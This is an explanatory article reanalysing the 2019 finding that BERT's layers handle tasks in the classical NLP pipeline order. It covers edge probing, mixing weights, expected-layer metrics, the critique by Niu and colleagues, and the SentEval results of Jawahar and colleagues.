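# Does BERT handle linguistic tasks in a fixed order of layers? Reanalyses of the 2019 pipeline finding

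## What did the 2019 study measure, and what order did it report?

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. It converts English text into vectors, which are lists of numbers, one for each token (a word or a fragment of a word). It does this in successive steps called layers. Each layer computes new vectors from those of the layer below, and a token's new vector can draw on the vectors of all the other tokens. By the upper layers, "bank" in a sentence about rivers has a different vector from "bank" in a sentence about loans.

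Older programs for analysing text worked in named steps. They first found the nouns and verbs, then parsed the sentence, and after further steps worked out which person a pronoun refers to. In 2019, Tenney, Das and Pavlick reported in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that BERT's layers handle these tasks in the same order, although nobody had built that order in. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined the claim in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* and concluded that this separation of tasks by layer "lacks conclusive empirical support".

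### BERT and the classical pipeline

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) presented the model in two sizes. BERT-base has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and BERT-large has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024. The input embedding, or layer 0, comes before the first layer. It supplies a stored vector for each of about 30,000 word pieces, with no information about the neighbouring words. To train the model, they picked 15% of the tokens in a text at random, hid most of them, and had the model predict the originals from the words on both sides. They also trained it to tell whether one passage really followed another. The training text was 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia. It had no grammatical labels, so the model learned whatever grammar its vectors contain by predicting words and matching passages.

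The classical pipeline is the traditional sequence of language-processing steps. *The Stanford CoreNLP Natural Language Processing Toolkit* (Manning, Surdeanu and colleagues, 2014) describes a widely used example. One component splits raw text into tokens and sentences, the next tags each token with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and further components mark names, parse the syntax and link expressions that refer to the same thing. Each component writes its results to a shared record that later components can use.

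Tenney, Das and Pavlick give the order as part-of-speech tagging, parsing, named entities, semantic roles (who did what to whom), and then coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). This order is somewhat idealised. The Stanford toolkit, which they cite as their example of a pipeline, marks names before it parses and has no step for semantic roles. It is generally agreed that parts of speech come early and coreference late, but the position of named entities is more a matter of convention.

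### Probes on frozen vectors

To find out whether a layer's vectors contain information such as parts of speech, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a linguistic label from the vectors. In the general method described in *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), researchers run the model on text that linguists have labelled, record the vectors at some layer, train the probe on part of the data and score it on the rest. A high score means that the label can be recovered from the vectors.

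Training changes only the probe, while BERT's weights stay frozen. BERT is usually fine-tuned, which adjusts all of its weights to suit the new task. Tenney, Das and Pavlick kept the model frozen because they wanted to know what its original training had put into its layers, and fine-tuning could have changed its vectors to fit the probe.

A high score may also reflect the probe more than the model. Belinkov reviews a test by Hewitt and Liang, who gave probes a control task with random labels, which they could solve only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the score on the real task minus the score on the control task. Selectivity tended to be high for linear probes and low for non-linear ones, which can fit more complicated patterns.

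The 2019 study uses a non-linear probe, so the worry about memorisation applies, but the design offers some protection because it compares the same kind of probe at different depths of the same model. The probe should already be able to memorise at layer 0 anything it can learn from word identity alone, and layer 0 is the baseline for comparing later layers.

### Edge probing and the eight tasks

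*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced edge probing, which puts different linguistic tasks into one format so that they can be compared. Part-of-speech tagging, for example, gives each word a label, while coreference links two phrases that may be far apart. The probe receives only the vectors for one or two spans of text and predicts the label of the span, or of the relation between the two. If it can predict that "Mary" is the pusher in "Mary pushed John" from the vectors for "Mary" and "pushed" alone, those vectors must carry information about the role.

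The probe first shrinks each vector to 256 numbers. When there are two spans, it learns a separate version of this step for each, so it can extract different information from a verb and its subject. It then averages the vectors in each span using learned weights. Finally, it joins the span vectors end to end and feeds them into a small two-layer network, which outputs a separate probability for each possible label, so several labels can be true at once.

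The spans come from the human annotation, so the probe only has to label each name or clause, not find it. This makes every task easier than it would be in a working pipeline. The score is F1, which combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the probe found.

The 2019 study used eight tasks from this suite. The last two columns below list the test scores Tenney, Xia and colleagues reported for BERT-large, first with the input embeddings alone and then with a mixture of all layers.

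| Task | Example and correct label | Dataset | F1, layer 0 only | F1, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | "brand" in "it is a global brand": noun | OntoNotes 5.0 | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| Constituents | "is a global brand": verb phrase | OntoNotes 5.0 | 69.0 | 87.0 |
| Dependencies | "Atmosphere" and "fun" in "Atmosphere is always fun": nominal subject | English Web Treebank | 80.2 | 95.4 |
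| Entities | "Disney": organisation | OntoNotes 5.0 | 91.8 | 96.5 |
| Semantic roles | "pushed" and "Mary" in "Mary pushed John": agent | OntoNotes 5.0 | 76.5 | 92.3 |
| Coreference | "Obama" and "the former president": same person, in a suitable context | OntoNotes 5.0 | 75.7 | 91.4 |
| Semantic proto-roles | "It" and "endorsed" in "It endorsed the White House strategy": awareness, existed afterwards | SPR1, from the Penn Treebank | 79.6 | 85.8 |
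| Relations | "burst" and "pressure", where water pressure caused a burst: cause and effect | SemEval 2010 Task 8 | 56.2 | 82.4 |

Syntax can be described in terms of constituents, which are the phrases in a sentence, or dependencies, which are the links between a word and the word it depends on. Semantic proto-roles replace a participant's single role with a list of properties, such as whether "Mary" was aware of pushing. The role labels follow PropBank, according to the conference poster for *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. Other annotation schemes would divide the same roles differently.

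The difference between the two columns of scores is what BERT's 24 layers add to the embeddings. For entities, the embeddings alone reach 91.8 and the layers add 4.7 points. For relations, the layers add 26.2 points. A statement about where in BERT a task "happens" applies only to this gain, which is more than five times as large for some tasks as for others.

### First measurement: mixing weights

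Tenney, Xia and colleagues had also found that intermediate layers matter. On constituent labeling, a probe using BERT-large's top layer and the embeddings scored 80.1, while a probe using a mixture of all layers scored 87.0. The natural next step was to examine the mixture.

The mixing formula comes from Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), who introduced it in *Deep contextualized word representations* for an earlier language model, ELMo. For BERT-base, with layers 0 to 12, the probe works on this vector for each token:

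h = γ · (s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + … + s₁₂h₁₂)

Here hₖ is the token's vector at layer k, γ is an overall scale factor, and the s are the mixing weights. The weights come from thirteen unrestricted numbers a₀ to a₁₂ by way of the softmax function:

sₖ = exp(aₖ) / (exp(a₀) + exp(a₁) + … + exp(a₁₂))

Softmax makes every weight positive and makes them sum to one. Training sets the weights together with the rest of the probe, separately for each task. Tenney, Das and Pavlick read a high weight as evidence that the layer holds more information about the task, and they summarise the weights by their centre of gravity, an average layer number:

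centre of gravity = 0·s₀ + 1·s₁ + 2·s₂ + … + 12·s₁₂

An average does not show the shape behind it. Weights piled up on layer 6 give a centre of gravity of 6, and so do thirteen equal weights. The study therefore also reports how far the weights depart from equality, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution:

K = s₀·log(13s₀) + s₁·log(13s₁) + … + s₁₂·log(13s₁₂)

K is zero when all the weights are equal and grows as the weight concentrates on a few layers. Without K, the centre of gravity can be misleading, because in BERT-large a task that draws equally on every layer has a centre of gravity at layer 12.

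The weights are also an imperfect measure of information because activations are distributed differently in different layers, as Peters and colleagues noted for ELMo. At the same weight, a layer whose vectors are larger in magnitude contributes more to the mixture.

### Second measurement: cumulative probes

Mixing weights are settings of the probe, so they do not show at what depth a given example becomes solvable. Training one probe per layer would not show this either, because the relevant information may be spread over several layers, and a higher layer may lose information that a lower one contained.

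Tenney, Das and Pavlick's answer was a series of cumulative probes. The first, P₀, has only layer 0. P₁ has a mixture of layers 0 and 1, P₂ a mixture of layers 0 to 2, and so on up to the full model. Each probe has about as many parameters as the one before it and strictly more information. The gain from one more layer is that layer's differential score:

Δₖ = F1(Pₖ) − F1(Pₖ₋₁)

The expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

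expected layer = (1·Δ₁ + 2·Δ₂ + … + 12·Δ₁₂) / (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₁₂)

The sum starts at layer 1, so it leaves out examples that the embeddings (layer 0) already solve, and it also leaves out those the full probe still gets wrong. For the remaining examples, the result is meant to approximate the layer at which the probe first gets an example right.

### A worked example, and why the expectation is "pseudo"

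Take an invented model with four layers and one task.

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing weight | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| F1 of the cumulative probe | 70 | 82 | 88 | 91 | 90 |
| Differential score | – | 12 | 6 | 3 | −1 |

The centre of gravity is 0.10 + 0.40 + 1.20 + 1.00 = 2.7. K is 0.19 with natural logarithms, out of a maximum of 1.61, so the weights are only mildly concentrated. The expected layer is (1·12 + 2·6 + 3·3 − 4·1) / (12 + 6 + 3 − 1) = 29/20 = 1.45.

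The two figures differ by more than a layer but do not contradict each other. The expected layer measures how early the probe's score rises, and most of the gain comes at layer 1. The centre of gravity measures which layers the probe draws on when it can use all of them, and it falls around layer 3.

In the last column, P₄ has all the information of P₃ but scores lower. The same drop occurs in the real data, in the last layer or two. Tenney, Das and Pavlick attribute it to overfitting, in which the new layer adds distracting features that the probe learns in training but that fail on new text. Dividing each differential score by their total gives shares of 0.60, 0.30, 0.15 and −0.05. These sum to one, but a probability cannot be negative, so they are not the chances of an example being solved at each layer. With a larger drop, the formula can give an impossible layer. Scores of 70, 80, 80,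 80 and 75 give differential scores of 10, 0, 0 and −5, and an "expected layer" of (10 − 20)/5 = −2, in a model whose layers run from 1 to 4.

The study gives a different reason for writing "(pseudo) expectation", which is that F1 is not an average over examples. Accuracy is such an average, so a six-point rise in accuracy means a net gain of six correct examples per hundred. F1 equals 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct labels the probe assigned, FP the number of wrong labels it assigned, and FN the number of correct labels it missed. If a probe has 60 TP, 20 FP and 40 FN, its F1 is 66.7. If one layer removes ten of the wrong labels, F1 rises to 70.6, and if the next layer removes the other ten, it rises to 75.0. Each layer corrected ten errors, but the first has a differential score of 3.9 points and the second 4.4. Differential scores are therefore only roughly proportional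 to the number of examples that each layer resolves.

### The order that the study reported

Tenney, Das and Pavlick report that both measurements show the same trend in BERT-large, with parts of speech earliest, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. BERT-base showed the same general order. Tasks also kept roughly the same position relative to the top of the model in both models, so the 24-layer pattern looks like a stretched copy of the 12-layer one.

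Versions of the order reported for *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) differ on named entities. The paper's abstract and the poster put them between parsing and semantic roles, as in the classical pipeline. The results section and another abstract, on Google's research site, leave them out. The order without them seems safer. Probes labelled many entities correctly from layer 1 on, which gives the task a low expected layer, but small gains continued through the upper layers and the mixing weights leaned weakly towards high layers. Tenney, Das and Pavlick suggest that the late gains may come from finer distinctions, such as whether a name refers to an organisation or a political territory.

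Tenney, Das and Pavlick also found that the mixing weights tended to concentrate on a few layers for syntactic tasks but generally spread across the network for semantic ones. Proto-roles and relations were the extreme cases, with nearly uniform weights and scores that kept improving almost to the top layer. They leave open whether BERT represents these phenomena poorly or semantic information is inherently harder to localise.

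Another possible explanation is the lack of training data. These two tasks have by far the smallest training sets of the eight, with about 7,600 and 6,900 labelled items, compared with 128,000 for entities and 2.1 million for parts of speech. A probe trained on so few examples may not learn sharp weights even if they would help. Either way, neither task belongs to the classical pipeline, and the claimed order does not include them.

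The two measurements also point to different depths. For many tasks in BERT-large, the largest differential scores fall in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights concentrate in layers 9 to 20. Tenney, Das and Pavlick attribute the early gains to shortcuts, since a probe can guess many cases from shallow statistics and needs the upper layers only for the hard ones. They also observe that the largest weights tend to fall on or just after the highest layers that still improve the score. This is consistent with the probe relying most on layers where the hard cases can also be solved.

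The explanation is plausible, but if easy cases largely determine a task's expected layer, a task can come out "early" because its test data contain many of them. The finding that semantic roles come after dependencies would then partly reflect differences between the two datasets.

### Single sentences and the study's own limits

Tenney, Das and Pavlick claim only that the order holds in aggregate. To examine individual sentences, they tracked the cumulative probes' predictions through the layers of BERT-base. Most words were uninformative (89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0), so they looked for sentences with several labels whose predictions stayed uncertain across layers, and included a few in the paper.

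One example sentence begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs". The probes at early layers label "toronto" as a place. By layers 2 to 3, the semantic-role probes identify it as the thing that someone smoked, meaning beat. The entity label shifts from place to organisation, the sports team, over layers 3 to 7, so semantic roles, supposedly a later step than entity labels, seem to come first here. Another sentence, in which "china today" is the name of a television network, follows the pipeline order closely. The part-of-speech label for "today" changes from common noun to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, the entity label changes from date to organisation in layers 4 to 5, and the correct semantic role appears from layer 6.

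The paper describes such shifts as the model revising its decisions. But each prediction comes from a separately trained probe, so a changed label shows only that different information has become recoverable. We also cannot estimate how often the order fails from a few hand-picked sentences.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick call their work exploratory and limit it to one encoder, BERT. They also caution that any probe can miss a pattern that is there or find one that plays no part in what the model does. Belinkov reports evidence for the second problem from an experiment he ran with Ravichander and Hovy. They trained models on data in which a linguistic property never varied, so it could not help with the task, but probes could still recover the property from the models' vectors.

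## Do the 2019 study's own numbers support the order?

For BERT-large, Tenney and colleagues reported a centre of gravity, based on the mixing weights, and an expected layer, based on the gains in score, for each of their eight tasks. A lower value on either metric places the task earlier in the network. The ranks below run from earliest to latest.

| Task | Centre of gravity | Rank | Expected layer | Rank |
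|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 11.68 | 1 | 3.39 | 1 |
| Constituents | 13.06 | 4 | 3.79 | 2 |
| Dependencies | 13.75 | 7 | 5.69 | 4 |
| Entities | 13.16 | 5 | 4.64 | 3 |
| Semantic roles | 13.63 | 6 | 6.54 | 5 |
| Coreference | 15.80 | 8 | 9.47 | 7 |
| Semantic proto-roles | 12.72 | 2 | 9.93 | 8 |
| Relations | 12.83 | 3 | 9.40 | 6 |

The two metrics rank 17 of the 28 pairs of the eight tasks in the same order and 11 in opposite orders. Kendall's tau, the rank correlation based on counting such pairs, is therefore (17 − 11)/28 = 0.21. Unrelated rankings would average zero, so this is poor agreement for two measurements that are supposed to show the same trend.

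However, ten of the 11 pairs that the two measures order differently involve proto-roles or relations. Proto-roles rank second on centre of gravity but eighth on expected layer, and relations rank third and sixth. In the remaining pair, dependencies come before semantic roles by 0.85 of a layer on expected layer but after them by 0.12 of a layer on centre of gravity.

On both metrics, parts of speech come first among the other six tasks, followed by constituents, then entities, then dependencies and semantic roles in one order or the other, and finally coreference. This is close to the classical pipeline, but if parsing is supposed to precede the labelling of names, dependency parsing is in the wrong place because it comes after entities.

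Seven of the eight tasks have centres of gravity within about two layers of each other in a 24-layer model, and only coreference is clearly separate. The expected layers are more widely spread, over six and a half layers.

### Why proto-roles and relations change places

Equal weights on every layer would give a centre of gravity of 12. The weights for proto-roles (centre of gravity 12.72) and relations (12.83) are nearly uniform, so these values are not evidence that BERT handles the two tasks around layer 12 or 13, let alone that it handles them before constituents.

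The expected layer has a similar neutral value of 12.5, which a task would get if its gains were equal across layers 1 to 24. Five of the other six tasks have centres of gravity above 12, so a task with flat weights looks early beside them. But all six have expected layers well below 12.5, so a task with evenly spread gains looks late. Proto-roles and relations therefore fall near the beginning of the centre-of-gravity ranking and near the end of the expected-layer ranking for the same reason, which is that they have no preferred depth.

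### What the correlations test

Niu and colleagues tested the order statistically instead of reading it off a chart. They calculated Pearson's correlation between each metric and the tasks' positions in the pipeline. The correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. For centre of gravity, it was 0.319, with a p-value of 0.44, meaning that unrelated numbers would produce a correlation at least this strong 44% of the time. For expected layer, it was 0.933, with a p-value of 0.0005.

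So one of the two metrics strongly supports the order, even in the critics' test. *Understand LLM*, a set of lecture slides on Niu's website, includes only the weak correlation.

The test needs a position number for each task, and numbering the tasks 1 to 8 from top to bottom of the table above reproduces the 0.319. (The expected layers in the table give 0.938, slightly more than the printed 0.933.) But this numbering makes proto-roles the seventh step and relations the eighth, while the order Tenney and colleagues claimed ends with coreference. The weak correlation therefore includes two steps they did not claim, and these are the two tasks for which centre of gravity is least informative.

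Recalculating the correlations for smaller sets of tasks gives a different picture:

| Tasks included | Centre of gravity | Expected layer |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| Six, without proto-roles and relations | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Five, also without entities | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Only constituents, dependencies, entities and semantic roles | 0.42 | 0.77 |

Without the two extra tasks, the metrics support the order about equally well. Dropping data points after seeing the result is usually suspect, but the claimed order never included these two tasks. Dropping the entity task is harder to defend, since some versions of the 2019 order may leave it out because it did not fit.

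The last row of the table shows how much the first and last tasks contribute. The four tasks between parts of speech and coreference have centres of gravity within 0.7 of a layer of each other, and their order on this metric is only loosely related to the pipeline. The 0.87 mostly reflects the low value for parts of speech and the high one for coreference. The same four tasks span 2.75 layers on expected layer, so that metric gives more information about their order.

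All of these correlations rest on very few data points. A conventional 95% confidence interval for the 0.319 runs from about −0.50 to 0.84, which includes both a moderate reverse order and a strong pipeline order. The interval is a rough guide, because the eight tasks are not a random sample of linguistic tasks. Still, it is wide enough that the weak correlation on this one metric is not evidence for or against the order.

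### Later, or only more spread out?

A stronger objection is that a high expected layer may reflect how evenly a task's gains are spread across layers. Niu and colleagues measured how concentrated each task's gains were by their Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution. This divergence correlated with pipeline position at −0.869 (p = 0.005), so tasks later in the pipeline had more evenly spread gains. They also report a correlation of −0.879 between difficulty and spread, but do not say how they measured difficulty.

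Tasks late in the pipeline are thus more semantic, harder and more spread out across layers. Eight tasks are too few to tell which of these properties raises the expected layer. Spread can raise it simply because the expected layer is a weighted average over layers.

Suppose that every task in a 24-layer model gets part of its gain from layer 1 and the rest in equal amounts from all 24 layers. If u is the share that is evenly spread, then

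expected layer = (1 − u)·1 + u·12.5 = 1 + 11.5u

The expected layer is 3.4 when u = 0.21, about the value for parts of speech, and 10.0 when u = 0.78, about the value for proto-roles. Values of u in between would reproduce all the other expected layers in the 2019 study. Yet in this invented model, every task has its largest gain at layer 1, and no layer specialises in anything.

BERT's real gains are less regular than those in the example, but the largest ones also come early. Niu and colleagues point out that the largest gain falls within the first four layers for all eight tasks, and in layer 1 for six of them. Locating each task at its largest gain would therefore put six tasks in layer 1. If the early gains come from shortcuts, as the 2019 study suggested, the order depends on the smaller gains in higher layers.

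They therefore propose a rival account of BERT, in which "stripes of surface, syntactic and semantic information" run in parallel through the layers, with the semantic information more evenly distributed. They consider the 2019 data equally consistent with this account.

The stripes are compatible with the reported order if it describes averages, but not if it describes a sequence of stages, in which BERT finishes parsing in one group of layers and starts on semantic roles in the next. In the invented model, the task with u = 0.21 has made 84% of its total gain by layer 6, while the task with u = 0.78 has made only about 42%. The second task therefore becomes solvable later on average, even though both draw on the same layers.

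The classical pipeline was arguably never that strict either. Niu and colleagues trace the idea to early machine translation, whose pioneers wanted each level of analysis to leave as much ambiguity open as possible for later levels. The strict version came only in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and writers soon added that it was a convenient abstraction. Niu and colleagues argue that the 2019 charts are too vague to establish even the earlier, looser pipeline with any precision, though the overlapping distributions might seem to fit it.

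The result that fits the stripes least well is the centre of gravity for coreference. Niu and colleagues say that the three most semantic tasks, coreference, proto-roles and relations, cannot be localised at all. This seems fair for proto-roles and relations. But coreference has a centre of gravity of 15.80, where equal weights would give 12, so its probe must put more weight on the upper layers. The weights need not peak at any particular layer to do this, since weights that rose in proportion to the layer number would give 16.3. Mixing weights also depend on the length of each layer's vectors, which is a problem for any argument from their exact values.

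### Is averaging layer numbers a fallacy?

Niu and colleagues object to the expected layer because it weights gains by layer number, which they call a "statistical fallacy." They say layer numbers are ordinal data, which give an order but no distances. In a race, for example, the winner may finish a second ahead of the runner-up, who finishes an hour ahead of third place. An average of finishing places ignores those gaps.

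They also describe the metric as a kind of "layer torque". Torque is the turning effect of a force, which grows with distance from the pivot. Similarly, a gain of one point at layer 24 adds as much to the numerator of the expected-layer formula as a gain of 24 points at layer 1.

The formula can be rewritten so that the multiplication by layer numbers disappears. Let Sₖ be the score of the cumulative probe that has layers 0 to k. For a model with 24 layers,

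expected layer = [(S₂₄ − S₀) + (S₂₄ − S₁) + … + (S₂₄ − S₂₃)] / (S₂₄ − S₀)

Each term in the numerator is a lower probe's shortfall from the full probe's score. The two formulas agree because a gain at layer 5, for example, is missing from the five probes ending at layers 0 to 4, so the sum of the shortfalls counts it five times. In the four-layer example from the previous section, with scores of 70, 82, 88, 91 and 90, the shortfalls are 20, 8, 2 and −1. Their sum, 29, divided by the total gain of 20 gives 1.45, as before.

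In this form, the expected layer is the average number of probes in the series that still lack a given point of the total gain. Averaging these counts is valid because layer 12 is twice as many processing steps from the embeddings as layer 6, whatever happens in those steps. The charge of fallacy is therefore too strong if the question is how many steps BERT needs.

The objection is stronger if the question is how much processing a task needs, because one layer near the bottom might change the vectors more than several layers higher up. The layer numbers would then be reliable only as an order, and the result of comparing averages could depend on the scale used.

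Suppose one task makes 60% of its gain at layer 1 and 40% at layer 20, and another makes all of its gain at layer 7. Their expected layers are 8.6 and 7, so the first task ranks later, even though it makes most of its gain six layers before the second makes any. If layers 8 to 20 did very little processing, it would be reasonable to call the first task earlier.

This ambiguity cannot arise when one task has completed a larger share of its gain than the other at every depth. That task will have the lower average whatever the distances between layers, as long as the layers stay in order. One task is always ahead in this way in the invented model with layer 1 and an even remainder. Checking this for the real tasks would require the gains at each layer, which the 2019 paper shows only as unlabelled bars.

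The critics' test, a Pearson correlation with the numbers 1 to 8, also treats the steps of the pipeline as equally far apart, though nobody knows the distance between parsing and semantic roles. Kendall's tau uses only the order. Tau between pipeline position and expected layer is 0.79 for all eight tasks and 0.87 for the six without proto-roles and relations. Tau between pipeline position and centre of gravity is 0.14 for the eight and 0.73 for the six. The pattern is the same as with Pearson's correlation, so the choice of statistic makes little difference.

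A bigger risk is treating the expected layer, which is an average, as the layer where BERT does the task. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (2021) describes it as a measure of "which layer in BERT is most needed for prediction". For relations that would be layer 9, but the gains are spread over nearly the whole model, so layer 9 may contribute no more than its neighbours. *Derivational Probing* (2025) still uses the metric, but describes its original purpose more cautiously, and this description is about as much as the average can support: it characterises a broad progression of abilities, not the exact layers where BERT builds particular structures.

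### Kendall values for each task

Niu and colleagues suggested analysing the whole sequence of gains instead of averaging them. For each task, they ranked the bars in the 2019 chart by height, with 1 for the largest gain, and calculated Kendall's tau between those ranks and the layer numbers 1 to 24. A value of 1 means every layer adds less than the one below it, and 0 means no trend. They expected deep tasks to have low values.

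| Task | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.659 |
| Dependencies | 0.493 |
| Coreference | 0.428 |
| Constituents | 0.413 |
| Entities | 0.377 |
| Semantic proto-roles | 0.370 |
| Semantic roles | 0.333 |
| Relations | 0.261 |

All eight values are positive, so gains tend to shrink towards the top of the model even for the most semantic tasks. The values correlate with pipeline position at −0.793 (p = 0.02), the direction the pipeline account predicts. Niu and colleagues stress that this is weaker than the −0.869 for concentration, and treat that as a reason to doubt the pipeline. With only eight points, the difference is weak evidence, since the 95% intervals, ignoring the signs, are roughly 0.20 to 0.96 and 0.42 to 0.98. The expected layer, which they had rejected, correlates with the order more strongly than concentration does.

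Coreference is, surprisingly, the third-shallowest task by tau, ahead of constituents and semantic roles, although it comes last among the six pipeline tasks on both original metrics. If tau were a good measure of depth, this would undermine one of the most secure parts of the order.

But tau measures how consistently the gains decline from layer to layer, not how late a task becomes solvable. Suppose one task's gains fall evenly, in the proportions 24, 23, 22 and so on down to 1. Its expected layer is 8.7. Another task might make almost all of its gain at layer 1, followed by tiny gains that also shrink at each layer. Its expected layer is close to 1, yet both tasks have a tau of 1. Ranking also gives tiny gains the same influence as large ones, so random differences among the upper layers, where most gains are small, can change the result. For coreference, the two original metrics seem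 the better guide.

### How much error the ranking can tolerate

Scores from trained probes are never exact. They sometimes drop when a layer is added. If overfitting is the cause, a score reflects both what the vectors contain and how well the probe generalises, and Niu and colleagues point out that the two are hard to separate. Random variation in training adds further error.

The rewritten formula shows where such errors do the most damage. The score of the full probe, S₂₄, appears in all 24 differences in the numerator. If G is the total gain in points and E the expected layer, a small error of e points in that one score shifts the expected layer by about

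e · (24 − E) / G

The effect is largest for tasks with a small total gain, such as entities (4.7 points). If the full probe for entities had scored about 0.3 points higher and nothing else had changed, the expected layer for entities would have risen from 4.64 to 5.69, the same as for dependencies. For parts of speech, an increase of less than 0.2 points would have removed the lead over constituents. The drops in score occur in the last layer or two, where S₂₄ is measured, so errors of this kind are a real possibility.

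The gap between the two ends of the pipeline is much less sensitive to scoring errors. Parts of speech would reach the expected layer of coreference only if the full probe's score, which is already close to 97 out of 100, were wrong by about 3.5 points.

Even an exact expected layer is an average over many different examples. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* reports a case where the overall averages are misleading about which of two tasks comes first, because the tasks' examples differ in context length (the number of tokens an example spans).

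## Can sentence-level probes tell syntactic layers from semantic layers?

In *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) used simpler probes to make a claim similar to the pipeline study's. They concluded that BERT holds surface information, such as sentence length, in its bottom layers, syntactic information in the middle and semantic information at the top. This order has three broad levels where the pipeline has five named steps, and its probes label whole sentences instead of words and phrases.

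The ten tasks come from SentEval, a toolkit for testing vectors that represent whole sentences. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) designed them for *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, with 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences per task. Jawahar and colleagues trained a separate probe for each task on each of the 12 layers of BERT-base. Each probe received only the vector of a special marker that BERT adds at the start of every input, which can collect information from all the words. The probes used no mixing weights or cumulative scores, so the result for layer 7 depends only on layer 7.

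For each task, the table gives the best layer, its accuracy in per cent, and all layers within one percentage point of that accuracy.

| Group | Task | What the probe must decide | Best layer | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Sentence length | Which of six length bands the sentence falls in | 3 (96.2) | 2–3 |
| Surface | Word content | Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 4 (69.8) | 4–5 |
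| Syntactic | Tree depth | How many levels the parse tree has, from 5 to 12 | 6 (41.3) | 2, 5–6 |
| Syntactic | Top constituents | Which of 20 sequences of phrases makes up the sentence | 7 (84.1) | 6–9 |
| Syntactic | Bigram shift | Whether two neighbouring words have changed places | 9 (87.0) | 9–12 |
| Semantic | Tense | Whether the main verb is present or past | 9 (90.0) | 5–12 |
| Semantic | Subject number | Whether the main subject is singular or plural | 6 (88.1) | 6–10 |
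| Semantic | Object number | Whether the direct object is singular or plural | 7 (82.2) | 4–9 |
| Semantic | Odd man out | Whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original | 12 (65.2) | 11–12 |
| Semantic | Coordination inversion | Whether two joined clauses have changed places | 9 (78.7) | 9–10 |

Three of the tasks involve detecting whether someone has altered the sentence. A bigram shift swaps two adjacent words, as in "What you are doing out there?" In an odd-man-out sentence, "spoonful" might replace the original "ploy". Coordination inversion produces sentences like "I can still feel each one, but they might be only memories", which are grammatical but put the clauses in an odd order.

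### The surface tasks produce most of the correlation

Niu and colleagues numbered the three groups 1, 2 and 3 and calculated Kendall's tau between each task's group number and its best layer. Tau is 0.596 for all ten tasks but only 0.269 for the eight syntactic and semantic ones.

Counting pairs shows why it drops. Both surface tasks peak at lower layers than all the others, so all 16 pairs of a surface task with another task follow the claimed order. Of the 15 pairs of a syntactic task with a semantic one, eight follow it, three reverse it and four have the same best layer. Randomly assigning three "syntactic" and five "semantic" labels to the eight tasks would produce agreement at least this good about 36% of the time. This result is no evidence of an order between syntax and semantics, but eight tasks could hardly have provided any unless the two groups had been almost completely separate.

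Niu and colleagues also assigned each task a different layer, choosing the assignment that maximises the product of the ten accuracies. Tau then falls to 0.455 for all tasks and to 0.049 for syntax against semantics. This is not obviously a better test, because BERT need not use a different layer for every task, but it does show that a task's layer can change with little loss of accuracy. Five tasks change layers, and none loses more than half a percentage point. Tense moves from layer 9 to layer 5, and subject number from layer 6 to layer 9.

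Tense is the extreme case, with accuracy between 89.7% and 90.0% from layer 6 to layer 11. That 0.3-point range is about the same as the standard error of a 90% score on 10,000 sentences. Comparisons between layers are probably somewhat more precise than that, since every layer is tested on the same sentences, but the choice of layer 9 as the best is still close to arbitrary.

The peaks also depend on the baseline. Jawahar and colleagues list each layer's advantage over an untrained copy of BERT. By that measure, subject number peaks at layer 9 instead of 6, and object number at layer 1 instead of 7.

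The result for surface features is much more robust. Accuracy on sentence length falls from 96.2 at layer 3 to 69.5 at layer 12, and from layer 6 upwards the trained model does worse than the untrained copy. Jawahar and colleagues suggest that training makes BERT store more complex information in place of such basic features.

### Which of the tasks are semantic?

In a footnote, Niu and colleagues agree with a reviewer that tense and number arguably belong to syntax or word form, so the labels "syntactic" and "semantic" may be wrong. Conneau and colleagues had called the boundary "somewhat arbitrary". They counted tense and number as semantic because a model that treats words as whole units has no access to their endings and must rely on what the sentence denotes. This description does not fit BERT very well, because an ending such as "-ed" or "-s" can be a separate token.

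The weak correlation depends on these labels, so the footnote matters. The table below keeps the same best layers but changes which of the eight tasks are expected to come late.

| Tasks expected to peak later | Pairs in expected order | Reversed | Same layer | Tau, best layers | Tau, one layer per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five "semantic" tasks | 8 | 3 | 4 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Odd man out and coordination inversion | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
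| These two and bigram shift | 13 | 0 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

If tense and number count as syntax, no pair of tasks contradicts the order that Jawahar and colleagues claimed. The critics' near-zero correlation therefore cannot show that syntax and semantics share the same layers, since it rests on a classification that the critics themselves doubt. But the reclassified results don't establish that syntax and semantics use different layers either, because only two semantic tasks remain, and two tasks chosen at random from the eight would fit the claimed order at least this well about 11% of the time.

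The third row, which groups the tasks by whether they test for tampering rather than by syntax and semantics, fits even better. When each task gets its own layer, the three tampering tasks take layers 10, 11 and 12. This separates them perfectly from the other five, so tau reaches 0.73, its maximum for groups of three and five with no shared layers. This grouping is a guess made after seeing the results, so it needs independent evidence. Still, the tasks differ in more than linguistic level. To detect a fault in a sentence, grammatical or not, a model may have to compare many words with their surroundings.

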